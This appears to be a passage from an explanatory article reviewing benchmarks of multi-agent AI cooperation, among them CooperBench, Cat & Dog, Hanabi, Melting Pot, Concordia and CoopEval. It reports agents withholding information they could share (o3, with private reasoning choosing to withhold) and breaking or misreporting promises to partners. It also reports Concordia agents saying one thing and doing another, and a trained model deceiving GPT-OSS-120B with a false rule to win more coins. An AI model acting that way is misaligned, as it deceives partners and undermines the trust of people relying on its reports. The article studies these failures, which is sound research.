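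| Model | Alone | In a pair | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 points | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 points | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 points | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 points | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 points | 27% |

The paper gives two headline figures for the relative loss, 30% on average and around 50% for the leading models. The leading models are the top three in the table, and their losses average 50% mostly because MiniMax loses more than the other two. "Nearly half" is more accurate for GPT-5 and Claude alone. That phrase comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an account based on interviews with the researchers. The average over all five models is lower because the two Qwen models lose less, and Qwen3-30B's score was already low with one agent.

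But this lowers the average only to 43%, not 30%. A second calculation in the paper, which adjusts for task difficulty, gives a loss of 41%. The abstract of the later conference version by Khatua and colleagues changes the wording to "at least 30%", which fits the counts. So 30% should be read as a lower bound, and a typical loss was somewhat over 40%.

The paper also reports that the gap is largest on tasks of medium difficulty. I'm sceptical of the finding for hard tasks, because the researchers define a task's difficulty by how many of the five models fail it alone. On the hardest tasks, every model failed alone, so a pair can't do worse than the baseline and the gap has to disappear. The smaller gap on easy tasks doesn't follow from the definition, and it fits the suggestion that agents coordinate better when the programming takes less effort.

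Two further comparisons suggest that the difficulty of the programming is unlikely to explain the failures. Pairs of agents using the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints completed 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents completed 3 out of 10, so the tasks can be done even when the work is split.

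#### What messages improved

Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. These made merge conflicts less common for most models but had no significant effect on the final success rate. For GPT-5, the stages of merging show how both can be true:

| GPT-5 pairs | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the standard merge only | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Success after keeping both sides of conflicts | 26.7% | 26.6% |
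| Success after the small model's clean-up | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but the later merging steps repaired mostly the same conflicts without messages. A tester who used only the standard merge would have concluded that messages raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half. The finding that messages don't help therefore depends on how many conflicts the merge can repair, and messages might be worth sending in a workplace with a stricter merging process.

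The agents mostly discussed where to edit and neglected what the code should do. In one task, each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent correctly wrote its option to be off by default, but the other reported that it was on by default, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

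Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned specific line numbers more often and asked fewer questions. Conflicts were also less common when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, occurring in 29% of those runs compared with 52% of the others. These are only correlations, and agents may well ask more questions because they are already having problems.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the other 26%, the agents never exchanged the information. Because the agents worked on separate copies, they couldn't check each other's claims, which makes broken promises more damaging than they would be in a shared folder.

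#### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more than a year old, and later results suggest that how a team is organized matters at least as much as which model it uses. On a subset of 47 CooperBench tasks, Du and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 alone and 13 in an ordinary pair, a 50% drop. Pairs of the same model completed 28 with the Relic system, in which agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software then enforces. That is a big improvement over ordinary pairs, but it is weak evidence that pairs beat a single agent, because a difference of two tasks out of 47 could easily be chance.

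On the full benchmark, Relic completed 371 of 469 tasks (79%). Du and colleagues had excluded the other 183 of the original 652 tasks as broken. If those tasks are impossible to pass, all the earlier scores were too low. Without them, GPT-5 would have completed 67% alone and 39% in a pair, so its absolute gap would grow from 20 to 28 points. Its relative gap would stay at 42%, because both scores would rise by the same factor. Relic's 79% shouldn't be compared with the original 28% without this correction.

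A May report from CooperBench (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in two other arrangements. When the agents could pull each other's changes through Git, a standard tool for sharing code, 32% of pairs ended up with two identical sets of changes. These pairs had synchronised so thoroughly that both agents kept the same feature and lost the other. When one agent acted as leader, the members' changes conflicted in 79% of cases. The leader resolved most of these conflicts, but 87% of the remaining failures came from a partial or broken merge. In both arrangements, the agents could write the features but had trouble combining them.

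### Unwilling or unable

A gap between solo and team scores doesn't show whether the agents were unable or unwilling to work together. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate these two causes by automating one side of an exchange at a time.

The test has ten agents running the same model, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like over 20 rounds. Sending a piece carries no penalty and the sender keeps its copy, so the test isn't a social dilemma. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

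The yardstick here is a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request truthfully and submits at once. Ten such programs complete about 204 tasks. (A solo baseline would make little sense, because one agent holding all the information would have nobody to ask.) The scores below are percentages of that total, for five of the eight models tested:

| Model | Normal play | Program makes all requests | Program answers all requests |
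|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

If a program makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them, so a low score points to withholding. If a program answers all the requests, the agents still have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score points to a lack of skill. By this logic, o3 has the skill to play but doesn't share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shares when asked but is bad at asking. The two models had fairly similar scores in normal play, so a tester couldn't have told from those scores alone that they needed different remedies.

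If o3-mini's problem were unwillingness to share, its score should stay about the same when a program makes the requests, but it fell from 50% to 17%. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests truthfully, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. The automation therefore seems to have changed o3-mini's behaviour as well as measuring it. One possible reason is the number of requests, since the program asks every holder for every missing piece in every round. Another is that agents may answer more readily when they are also asking for something. GPT-5-mini's score also fell, from 39% to 19%. I therefore think the label "unwilling" is well supported for o3, which scored about the same with and without automated requests, but not for o3-mini.

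There is other evidence that some models hold back by choice. Yadav and colleagues found private reasoning in which agents explicitly decided to withhold information, though they caution that such reasoning may justify a choice after the fact. A small bonus for each truthful answer also improved the results of models that shared too little, which would be hard to explain if they lacked the ability. Models that lacked skill gained more from step-by-step instructions, which roughly doubled their performance.

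The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less rests mainly on the contrast between o3 and o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, this result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

The baseline so far has mostly been one agent, but when a job divides easily into separate parts, the natural alternative to a team is a set of agents that work independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares the two in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In the coordinated version, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. In the independent version, each agent searched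 a section assigned to it. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21.

This overstates the benefit of coordination, because the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens and the independent ones used 6.5 million. Also, about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look.

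| Measure | Coordinated | Independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

Adjusting for tokens cuts the advantage from almost 13 times to three, and also matching the search area cuts it to about one and a half. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable at that last ratio, which is reasonable because one side of it is based on only 21 flaws. The last row may slightly understate the coordinated agents' performance because it counts all their tokens, including those used outside the core directories.

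The flaws found elsewhere also matter, because deciding where to search was part of the coordinated agents' work. But these agents could both communicate and search anywhere, while the independent agents could do neither. A third group that could search anywhere but not communicate would show how much each difference contributed.

Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, so the independent agents found 9 that the much larger search had missed. The task also suited a team, because an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't harm anyone else's work. Anthropic's agents had much more trouble when they built a game together and depended on each other's code.

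## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

CooperBench's pairs and most of the maze pairs ran two copies of the same model. Testing an agent with copies of itself is called self-play. Cross-play pairs agents that were developed separately, which is closer to what happens when one company's agent has to deal with another's. An agent can do very well in self-play and badly in cross-play, because copies tend to share arbitrary habits that separately developed agents don't.

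Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, isolate this problem in a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to name the animal. The pair earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light bulb on Bob's side or leave it off, both for free, or she can pay 5 to remove the wall. (Either player can also quit for a small payoff.)

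Two agents earn 10 every time if they agree on whether a lit bulb means "cat" or "dog". If they disagree, they lose 10 every time, even though neither plays worse than the other. Alice should therefore remove the wall when she plays with a stranger, which gives the pair a safe 10 − 5 = 5.

Hayler and colleagues told the models how the scoring worked and asked them to aim for a high score with other agents. The table gives the average over five games for each pairing, with self-play in bold.

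| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | **0** | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | **7** | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | **6** |

A model's cross-play score is the average of its six results with other models, three as Alice and three as Bob. Both roles count because swapping them can change the result, as it did in the maze when o3 and GPT-4.1-mini switched who spoke first. For DeepSeek, the average is (−1 + 3 − 1 + 6 + 5 − 1) / 6 = 1.8. Gemini gets 4.0, Grok 3.7 and GPT-5.2 2.2. DeepSeek has the best self-play score of the four but the worst cross-play score, while Grok is last in self-play and second in cross-play.

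Each cell covers only five games, so one wrong guess instead of a right one lowers it by 4 points, and this ranking could easily be due to chance. Gemini's row is more reliable, since the model removed the wall in all 20 games and scored exactly 5 each time.

The gap was larger when five models wrote programs that each played both roles. These programs averaged 9.75 when paired with themselves, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models. Two agents that use the same model are therefore not necessarily compatible. Many of the programs matched animals to signals by some "natural" order, but some put "on" first and others put "off" first. Alphabetical order is also ambiguous because it depends on the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", but in German, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

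An average can also hide how a pair gets its points. In another of the games, one pair could always take a safe 8 points, while another could follow a convention that earns 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest. Both pairs average 8, but only the second ever fails completely. Hayler and colleagues therefore report a failure rate alongside the average.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and ad hoc teamwork

Researchers were working on this problem before language models could play such games. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) defines ad hoc teamwork as collaboration with previously unknown partners without prior coordination. Zero-shot coordination is a related term for cases where developers may agree on a general training method but not on how to play any particular game.

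Much of the early work used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Players share one score, up to 25. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) scored about 24 when playing with copies of themselves, but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Copies that train together can develop a private code for hints, which new partners don't understand.

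Some agents do almost as well with others as with themselves. *The Convention Gap* (2026) includes a cross-play table of seven older Hanabi programs, with 100 games for each pairing. One program, Piers, scored 17.6 with itself and 17.3 with another, IGGI. Both scores are well below 24, but Piers's score barely depended on having a copy of itself as a partner.

Researchers have used Overcooked, a video game about cooks sharing a kitchen, to test agents with human partners. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), work from 2019 achieved far higher scores for teams of people and AI than agents trained only by self-play did. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), results in Overcooked-style kitchens varied widely with both the partner and the layout, so a result from one kitchen with one partner is weak evidence of an agent's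 general ability to work with strangers.

### Melting Pot: separating the rules from the other players

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned testing with strangers into a general protocol. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the world and its rules, such as the map and what each action does. The background population is the set of other players.

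Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background population until the test. If the agents then do badly, unfamiliar players are a more likely cause than unfamiliar rules. New tests also take little work to create, because adding a new population to an old substrate makes a new scenario. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

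Leibo and colleagues motivate the protocol with a maker of self-driving cars, who doesn't know whether the company's cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. They therefore test the focal agents (the ones under evaluation) in three modes:

- **Resident mode:** the focal agents are the majority. This tests whether their way of cooperating survives a few unfamiliar players.
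- **Visitor mode:** the focal agents are the minority. This often tests whether they can recognise and follow other players' conventions.
- **Universalization mode:** copies of a single focal agent fill every place. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

Testing an agent with copies of itself can reveal that its original group had divided up the work. In a game about chemical reactions, one group of agents did well together but badly when the tester filled every place with copies of one member, because some had learned specialised jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

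Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" agents on the whole group's reward instead of each agent's own. In two of the games, these agents scored about as well as selfish agents during training but came closer to random play when tested with unfamiliar partners. They had only met cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game where players have to clean a shared river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

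Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the focal players only. Background players earned more, on average, alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, but the main score doesn't measure this benefit. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background players' rewards as a secondary measure, which seems essential if those players stand in for people.

### The Concordia Contest

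In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to language-model agents. Their contest in late 2024 had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams could change only the surrounding program, which handles memory, planning, prompts and so on, so they couldn't win by using a better model.

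The contest used five types of scenario, all played in ordinary language with a game master deciding what happened:

| Scenario | What the players do | What makes cooperation difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub for the evening | They have different favourites, and pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate the price of fruit | Each wants a better price, but both lose if there is no deal |
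| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages | A strike needs enough workers, but anyone who keeps working still gets paid |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | They also have to satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | They can break the promises they have just made |

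During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, place, number of players and background characters. Most of these characters were open to cooperation, but Smith and colleagues included some who weren't, to check whether agents would adapt.

Each scenario ran in resident or visitor mode. Using both modes makes it harder for an agent that cooperates only with copies of itself to succeed. One team's agent tried to detect such copies, which could help in resident mode but not when it was the only visitor. It finished 20th of 26 (the 25 submissions plus a baseline), though its rank doesn't show whether the detection helped or hurt.

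#### Who decides what counts as cooperation

The protocol scores a focal agent by the share of all players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. Roughly, if four of five players choose the cooperative option, the score is 0.8. A single score means little on its own, because the other players may have cooperated anyway. Scores become informative when different agents take the same place in the same scenario.

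The contest ranked agents by their individual results, which a language model scored. This ranking reflects how well agents cooperate only if cooperating improves their individual results. Smith and colleagues tried to design the scenarios so that it would.

This approach requires designers to decide in advance which strategies are cooperative, and they could be wrong. To reduce this risk, Smith and colleagues restrict the test to situations where the label is fairly clear. They follow the economist Thomas Schelling in reducing complicated interactions to a choice between two options. They also base the background characters on familiar human types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn negotiator and the person who cooperates only if others do. With this approach, they don't have to decide how much one person's gain is worth compared with another's loss, a problem with no agreed solution.

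That is a reasonable defence of the haggling scenarios, where both merchants prefer a deal to no deal. It works less well for the strike, because the boss is also a character. Striking is cooperative if the tester counts only the workers, but the boss might call it collusion. With fixed labels, agents also can't get credit for a good solution that the designers didn't think of. Some contestants reported that the ratings didn't always match their idea of cooperation.

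#### Elo ratings and the choice of opponents

Raw scores from different scenarios aren't comparable, so Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly with Elo, a rating system best known from chess. It predicts each result from the difference between two ratings and then adjusts both according to how wrong the prediction was:

- expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))
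- new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. K sets how far one result can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice.

After the first round of evaluation, the agent in2ai_megamind led with a rating of 1588, and taehun_cgcal was fourth with 1564. In a match between them, taehun_cgcal's expected result would be 1 / (1 + 10^(24/400)) = 0.47, so if it won, it would gain 32 × (1 − 0.47) = 17 points and rise to 1581. The leader would lose 17 and fall to 1571. Because one win would reverse their order, small differences in rating mean little. Against the baseline, rational_agent, which had 1477, taehun_cgcal's expected result would be 0.62, and a win would gain it only 12 points.

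In the first round, the agents met background characters that the organisers had written. The five highest-rated agents and the baseline then played one another in a final cross-play round:

| Agent | First round: rank (Elo) | Final round: rank (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| super_agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
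| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |
| in2ai_megamind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |

The leader of the first round came last in the final, behind even the baseline. The winner of the final was rated 1564 among all 26 agents in the first round and 1561 among six mostly strong agents in the final. Ratings average 1500 in each round, so the 1561 is the better result.

The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, came last in the final, but that placing is less certain than the winner's. Smith and colleagues recalculated the final rankings with three voting methods, which treat results as votes for one agent over another. All three methods kept the same top three agents but put in2ai_megamind fourth. That was still a large drop, since it had been first or second under every method in the first round. Its developers had designed it to choose whichever "expert" personality would best counter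 its opponents. This approach may work better against the organisers' characters than against other contestants' agents, which could explain the drop, but the contest didn't test this.

To learn how an agent will do in a particular market, a tester should choose opponents that resemble the ones in that market. The tester could instead weight each opponent by how common its strategy would become in a population.

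#### What the best agents did, and where agents failed

The winning agent's developer describes its main idea as finding common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. The runner-up first worked out the situation and the other players from its observations, then asked the model to reason about them as a trusted adviser would. The third-place agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the lowest expected loss. These descriptions come from the contestants, and nobody removed the features one at a time to see which mattered.

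The agents did poorly overall. Their average score was 0.43, where 1 is the theoretical maximum, and only five were clearly better than the baseline.

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is a form of norm enforcement, in which an agent has to notice that someone isn't cooperating and respond in a way that makes not cooperating less attractive. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at this, while the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade. Agents also lost track of their goals, made selfish choices, and said one thing but did another.

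Persuasion itself may not fully explain the low scores. Four of the five scenario types have the persuasion label, all except Haggling, so persuasion may seem difficult partly because haggling was easier for some other reason, such as having simpler rules. Labels that varied within each scenario type would separate these explanations better.

Several contestants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios, in which case the low scores don't show the best that language models can do. Gemma 2 was a small model even by 2024 standards, so the contest is better evidence about how to run such a test than about current agents.

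### Newer models and human partners

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models at Hanabi. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. For cross-play, they put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. In self-play, Grok averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Including Grok raised a five-player team's score by about 1.7 points, even though Grok took only a fifth of the turns.

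That looks much better than the trained Hanabi agents' results, but it comes from only one pair of models, both now old. Low scores may also make it easier for a mixed team to avoid a drop. An agent that scores 24 with a copy of itself can lose many points with a partner that doesn't know its code, whereas a team scoring 11 can improve with a partner that makes fewer mistakes.

Hayler and colleagues have two objections to the Hanabi scores. The first is that the strongest agents had a program working out for them what each card could be. This doesn't affect the cross-play result, because the agents in that test had to keep track themselves. The second objection, which does apply to that result, is that Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after it ran out of lives. Under the usual rules for Hanabi research, that team would score 0.

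More capable models don't reliably handle strangers better. In Cat & Dog, the share of games in which Alice removed the wall depended heavily on how much reasoning Hayler and colleagues allowed:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |

The older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B almost always did. More reasoning helped all three models in the table, but it tended to hurt smaller ones such as GPT-5 mini, which became more likely to invent a convention and assume that Bob shared it. GPT-5.2 also did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

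Hayler and colleagues largely fixed this with a short instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. All 16 pairings in the table of Cat & Dog scores then got exactly 5. But the same instruction can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to establish a convention, Grok 4.1 Fast paired with a copy of itself averaged 96 out of 100 without the instruction and 50 with it. A tester should therefore include both one-off and repeated meetings, because one-off meetings alone would make an agent that always plays safe look ideal.

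Language models did better when the clues had a meaning that people would also recognise. In a game called Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which of its partner's cards is the target. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the partner has to infer that any other target would have had a more obvious hint. Pairs of different models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did about as well as people had in an earlier study and used the same strategies. This is encouraging for work with human partners, but the models played only with each other.

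*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers routinely use cross-play with artificial partners as a stand-in for work with people, but rarely check whether the rankings hold with people. It plans to test this by having 100 people each play a game alone and with four types of agent. Each person's solo score will serve as the baseline, so that a skilled player doesn't make an agent look good. However, *CollabBench* (2026) argues that tests in games often measure only efficiency and overlook the social side of working with a person, so two agents could earn the same score even if people would much rather play with one of them.

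## Scoring agents whose interests partly conflict

In Cat & Dog and Hanabi, the partners share one score. In a social dilemma, each player has its own payoff, so a tester needs to measure separately how generous an agent is, how hard it is to exploit and how much it earns. For example, an agent that always cooperates is generous but easy to exploit, while one that always defects can't be exploited but earns little once its partners stop cooperating.

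### Several scores from one short game

Suppose A and B play six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | C | D | C | C | |
| B's move | C | D | D | C | C | D | |
| A's payoff | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | **11** |
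| B's payoff | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | **21** |

The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative. It was 5/6 (83%) for A and 3/6 (50%) for B. A earned about half as much as B despite cooperating more.

The joint payoff is 32. Six rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned 36, so the pair got 89% of the best possible total. This percentage overstates how well they cooperated, because two agents that always defect would still get 12, or 33%. If mutual defection counts as 0 and mutual cooperation as 1, the pair scores (32 − 12) / (36 − 12) = 0.83.

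One measure of equality is the lower payoff divided by the higher, which here is 11/21 = 0.52. Two agents that always defect would score a perfect 1, so this ratio means little without the joint payoff.

An agent's exploitability is the most a partner could earn against it, minus what that partner would earn from steady cooperation. B earned 21, 3 more than the 18 from steady cooperation, but another partner might have earned more. A's moves fit this rule: cooperate unless the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. A partner that knew the rule would defect in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 6 and earn 26, leaving A with 6. A's exploitability is therefore 26 − 18 = 8. An agent that always cooperates would have an exploitability of 12. An agent that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move (tit-for-tat) would have an exploitability of only 2, because the partner's best option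 is to cooperate until the final round and then defect.

A simpler indicator is how an agent responds to its partner's last move. A cooperated after all three of B's cooperative moves that it could respond to, and after one of B's two defections. *SODE* (2026) uses a similar measure, scoring agents on how much their cooperation drops after a betrayal. A low or negative drop means that the agent keeps cooperating with partners who exploit it. In the repeated games that Affonso ran, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after cooperation (14.3%) than after defection (22.2%), so an opponent could get more cooperation out of it by defecting.

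### Searching for an exploiter

A tester can't write down a language model's strategy as a rule and calculate the best reply, so they have to search for that reply. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, searched by training a second agent against the one being tested. In their game, two players divide some coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best by describing their hands honestly and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

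The researchers kept GPT-OSS-120B's weights fixed, set it to low reasoning effort, and trained a much smaller Qwen model to earn as much as possible against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Its messages sometimes included the false claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS's replies accepted this and requested fewer coins.

They also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which teaches an agent to reward or punish its partner according to how well the agent itself has been doing. New opponents trained against these agents learned to cooperate, because they couldn't earn more by exploiting them.

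| Pairing | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector with defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

With this protection, the agents earned about 8 points less with each other than pure cooperators did. Two of the eight training runs also produced greedy agents. A search like this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a longer search or a different method might find a better exploiter.

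### The same agents in two populations

A ranking of agents by payoff can reverse as the population adapts. For example, three agents might play ten rounds with each other, using the same payoffs as before. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one plays tit-for-tat.

| Agent | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against tit-for-tat | Average, equal mix | Average, adapted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
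| Cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20.0 | **30** |
| Defector | 50 | 10 | 14 | **24.7** | 19 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.0 | **30** |

In an equal mix, the defector comes first because it scores 50 against cooperators, who make up a third of its opponents. Suppose people copy successful strategies, so that in each generation an agent's share of the population is multiplied by its score divided by the average score, a rule called replicator dynamics. Defectors spread for a few generations, but as cooperators become rarer, defectors score less and lose ground to tit-for-tat. The population ends up at about 86% tit-for-tat and 14% cooperators. A defector entering it would score 0.14 × 50 + 0.86 × 14 = 19 and come last.

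This outcome depends on the starting mix. Without tit-for-tat, the defectors would have taken over. The adapted ranking also doesn't reflect exploitability. The cooperator is as exploitable as before, but it ties for first because no agents are left to exploit it.

### CoopEval and its four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used both kinds of population to compare ways of making cooperation pay. They chose four social dilemmas:

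- **Prisoner's dilemma:** 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects.
- **Public goods:** three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributed point returns 1.5 to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both reach 2.
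- **Trust:** an investor decides whether to hand over more money, while the partner decides, without seeing this choice, whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every model played every other model in each position, three times per combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms to each game. The prisoner's dilemma shows how the mechanisms work.

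With **repetition**, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If both always cooperate, each scores 2 points per round, for an average of 10. A player who always defects, against a partner who responds to the first defection by defecting in every later round, scores 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 7 on average.

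With **reputation**, players get a new partner every round and see that partner's record. A richer version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.

With **mediation**, a player can let a mediator choose its move by a publicly known rule. A good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Under this rule, a player never earns less by delegating than by choosing its own move.

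With **contracts**, players can agree on payments. If each cooperator receives 2 from the other player, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation as an equilibrium. The proof assumes a high enough chance of another round in the two repeated mechanisms and, for reputation, the richer records. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish which equilibrium the models will reach. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The columns for single games are rescaled from the study's raw payoffs.

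| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, richer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
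| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | **0.80** | 1.00 |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because they were the only mechanism that worked well in the three-player game. Simple repetition did better than contracts in the trust game.

The last column comes from 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated reliably. The models themselves didn't change, so the near-perfect averages describe only those that remained. GPT-4o, for example, still scored only 0.25 under mediation against the final population.

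Selection also changed the rankings. In one example of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second to fifth of six. This drop is larger than in the study's averages for the same game, where the model fell from first to third.

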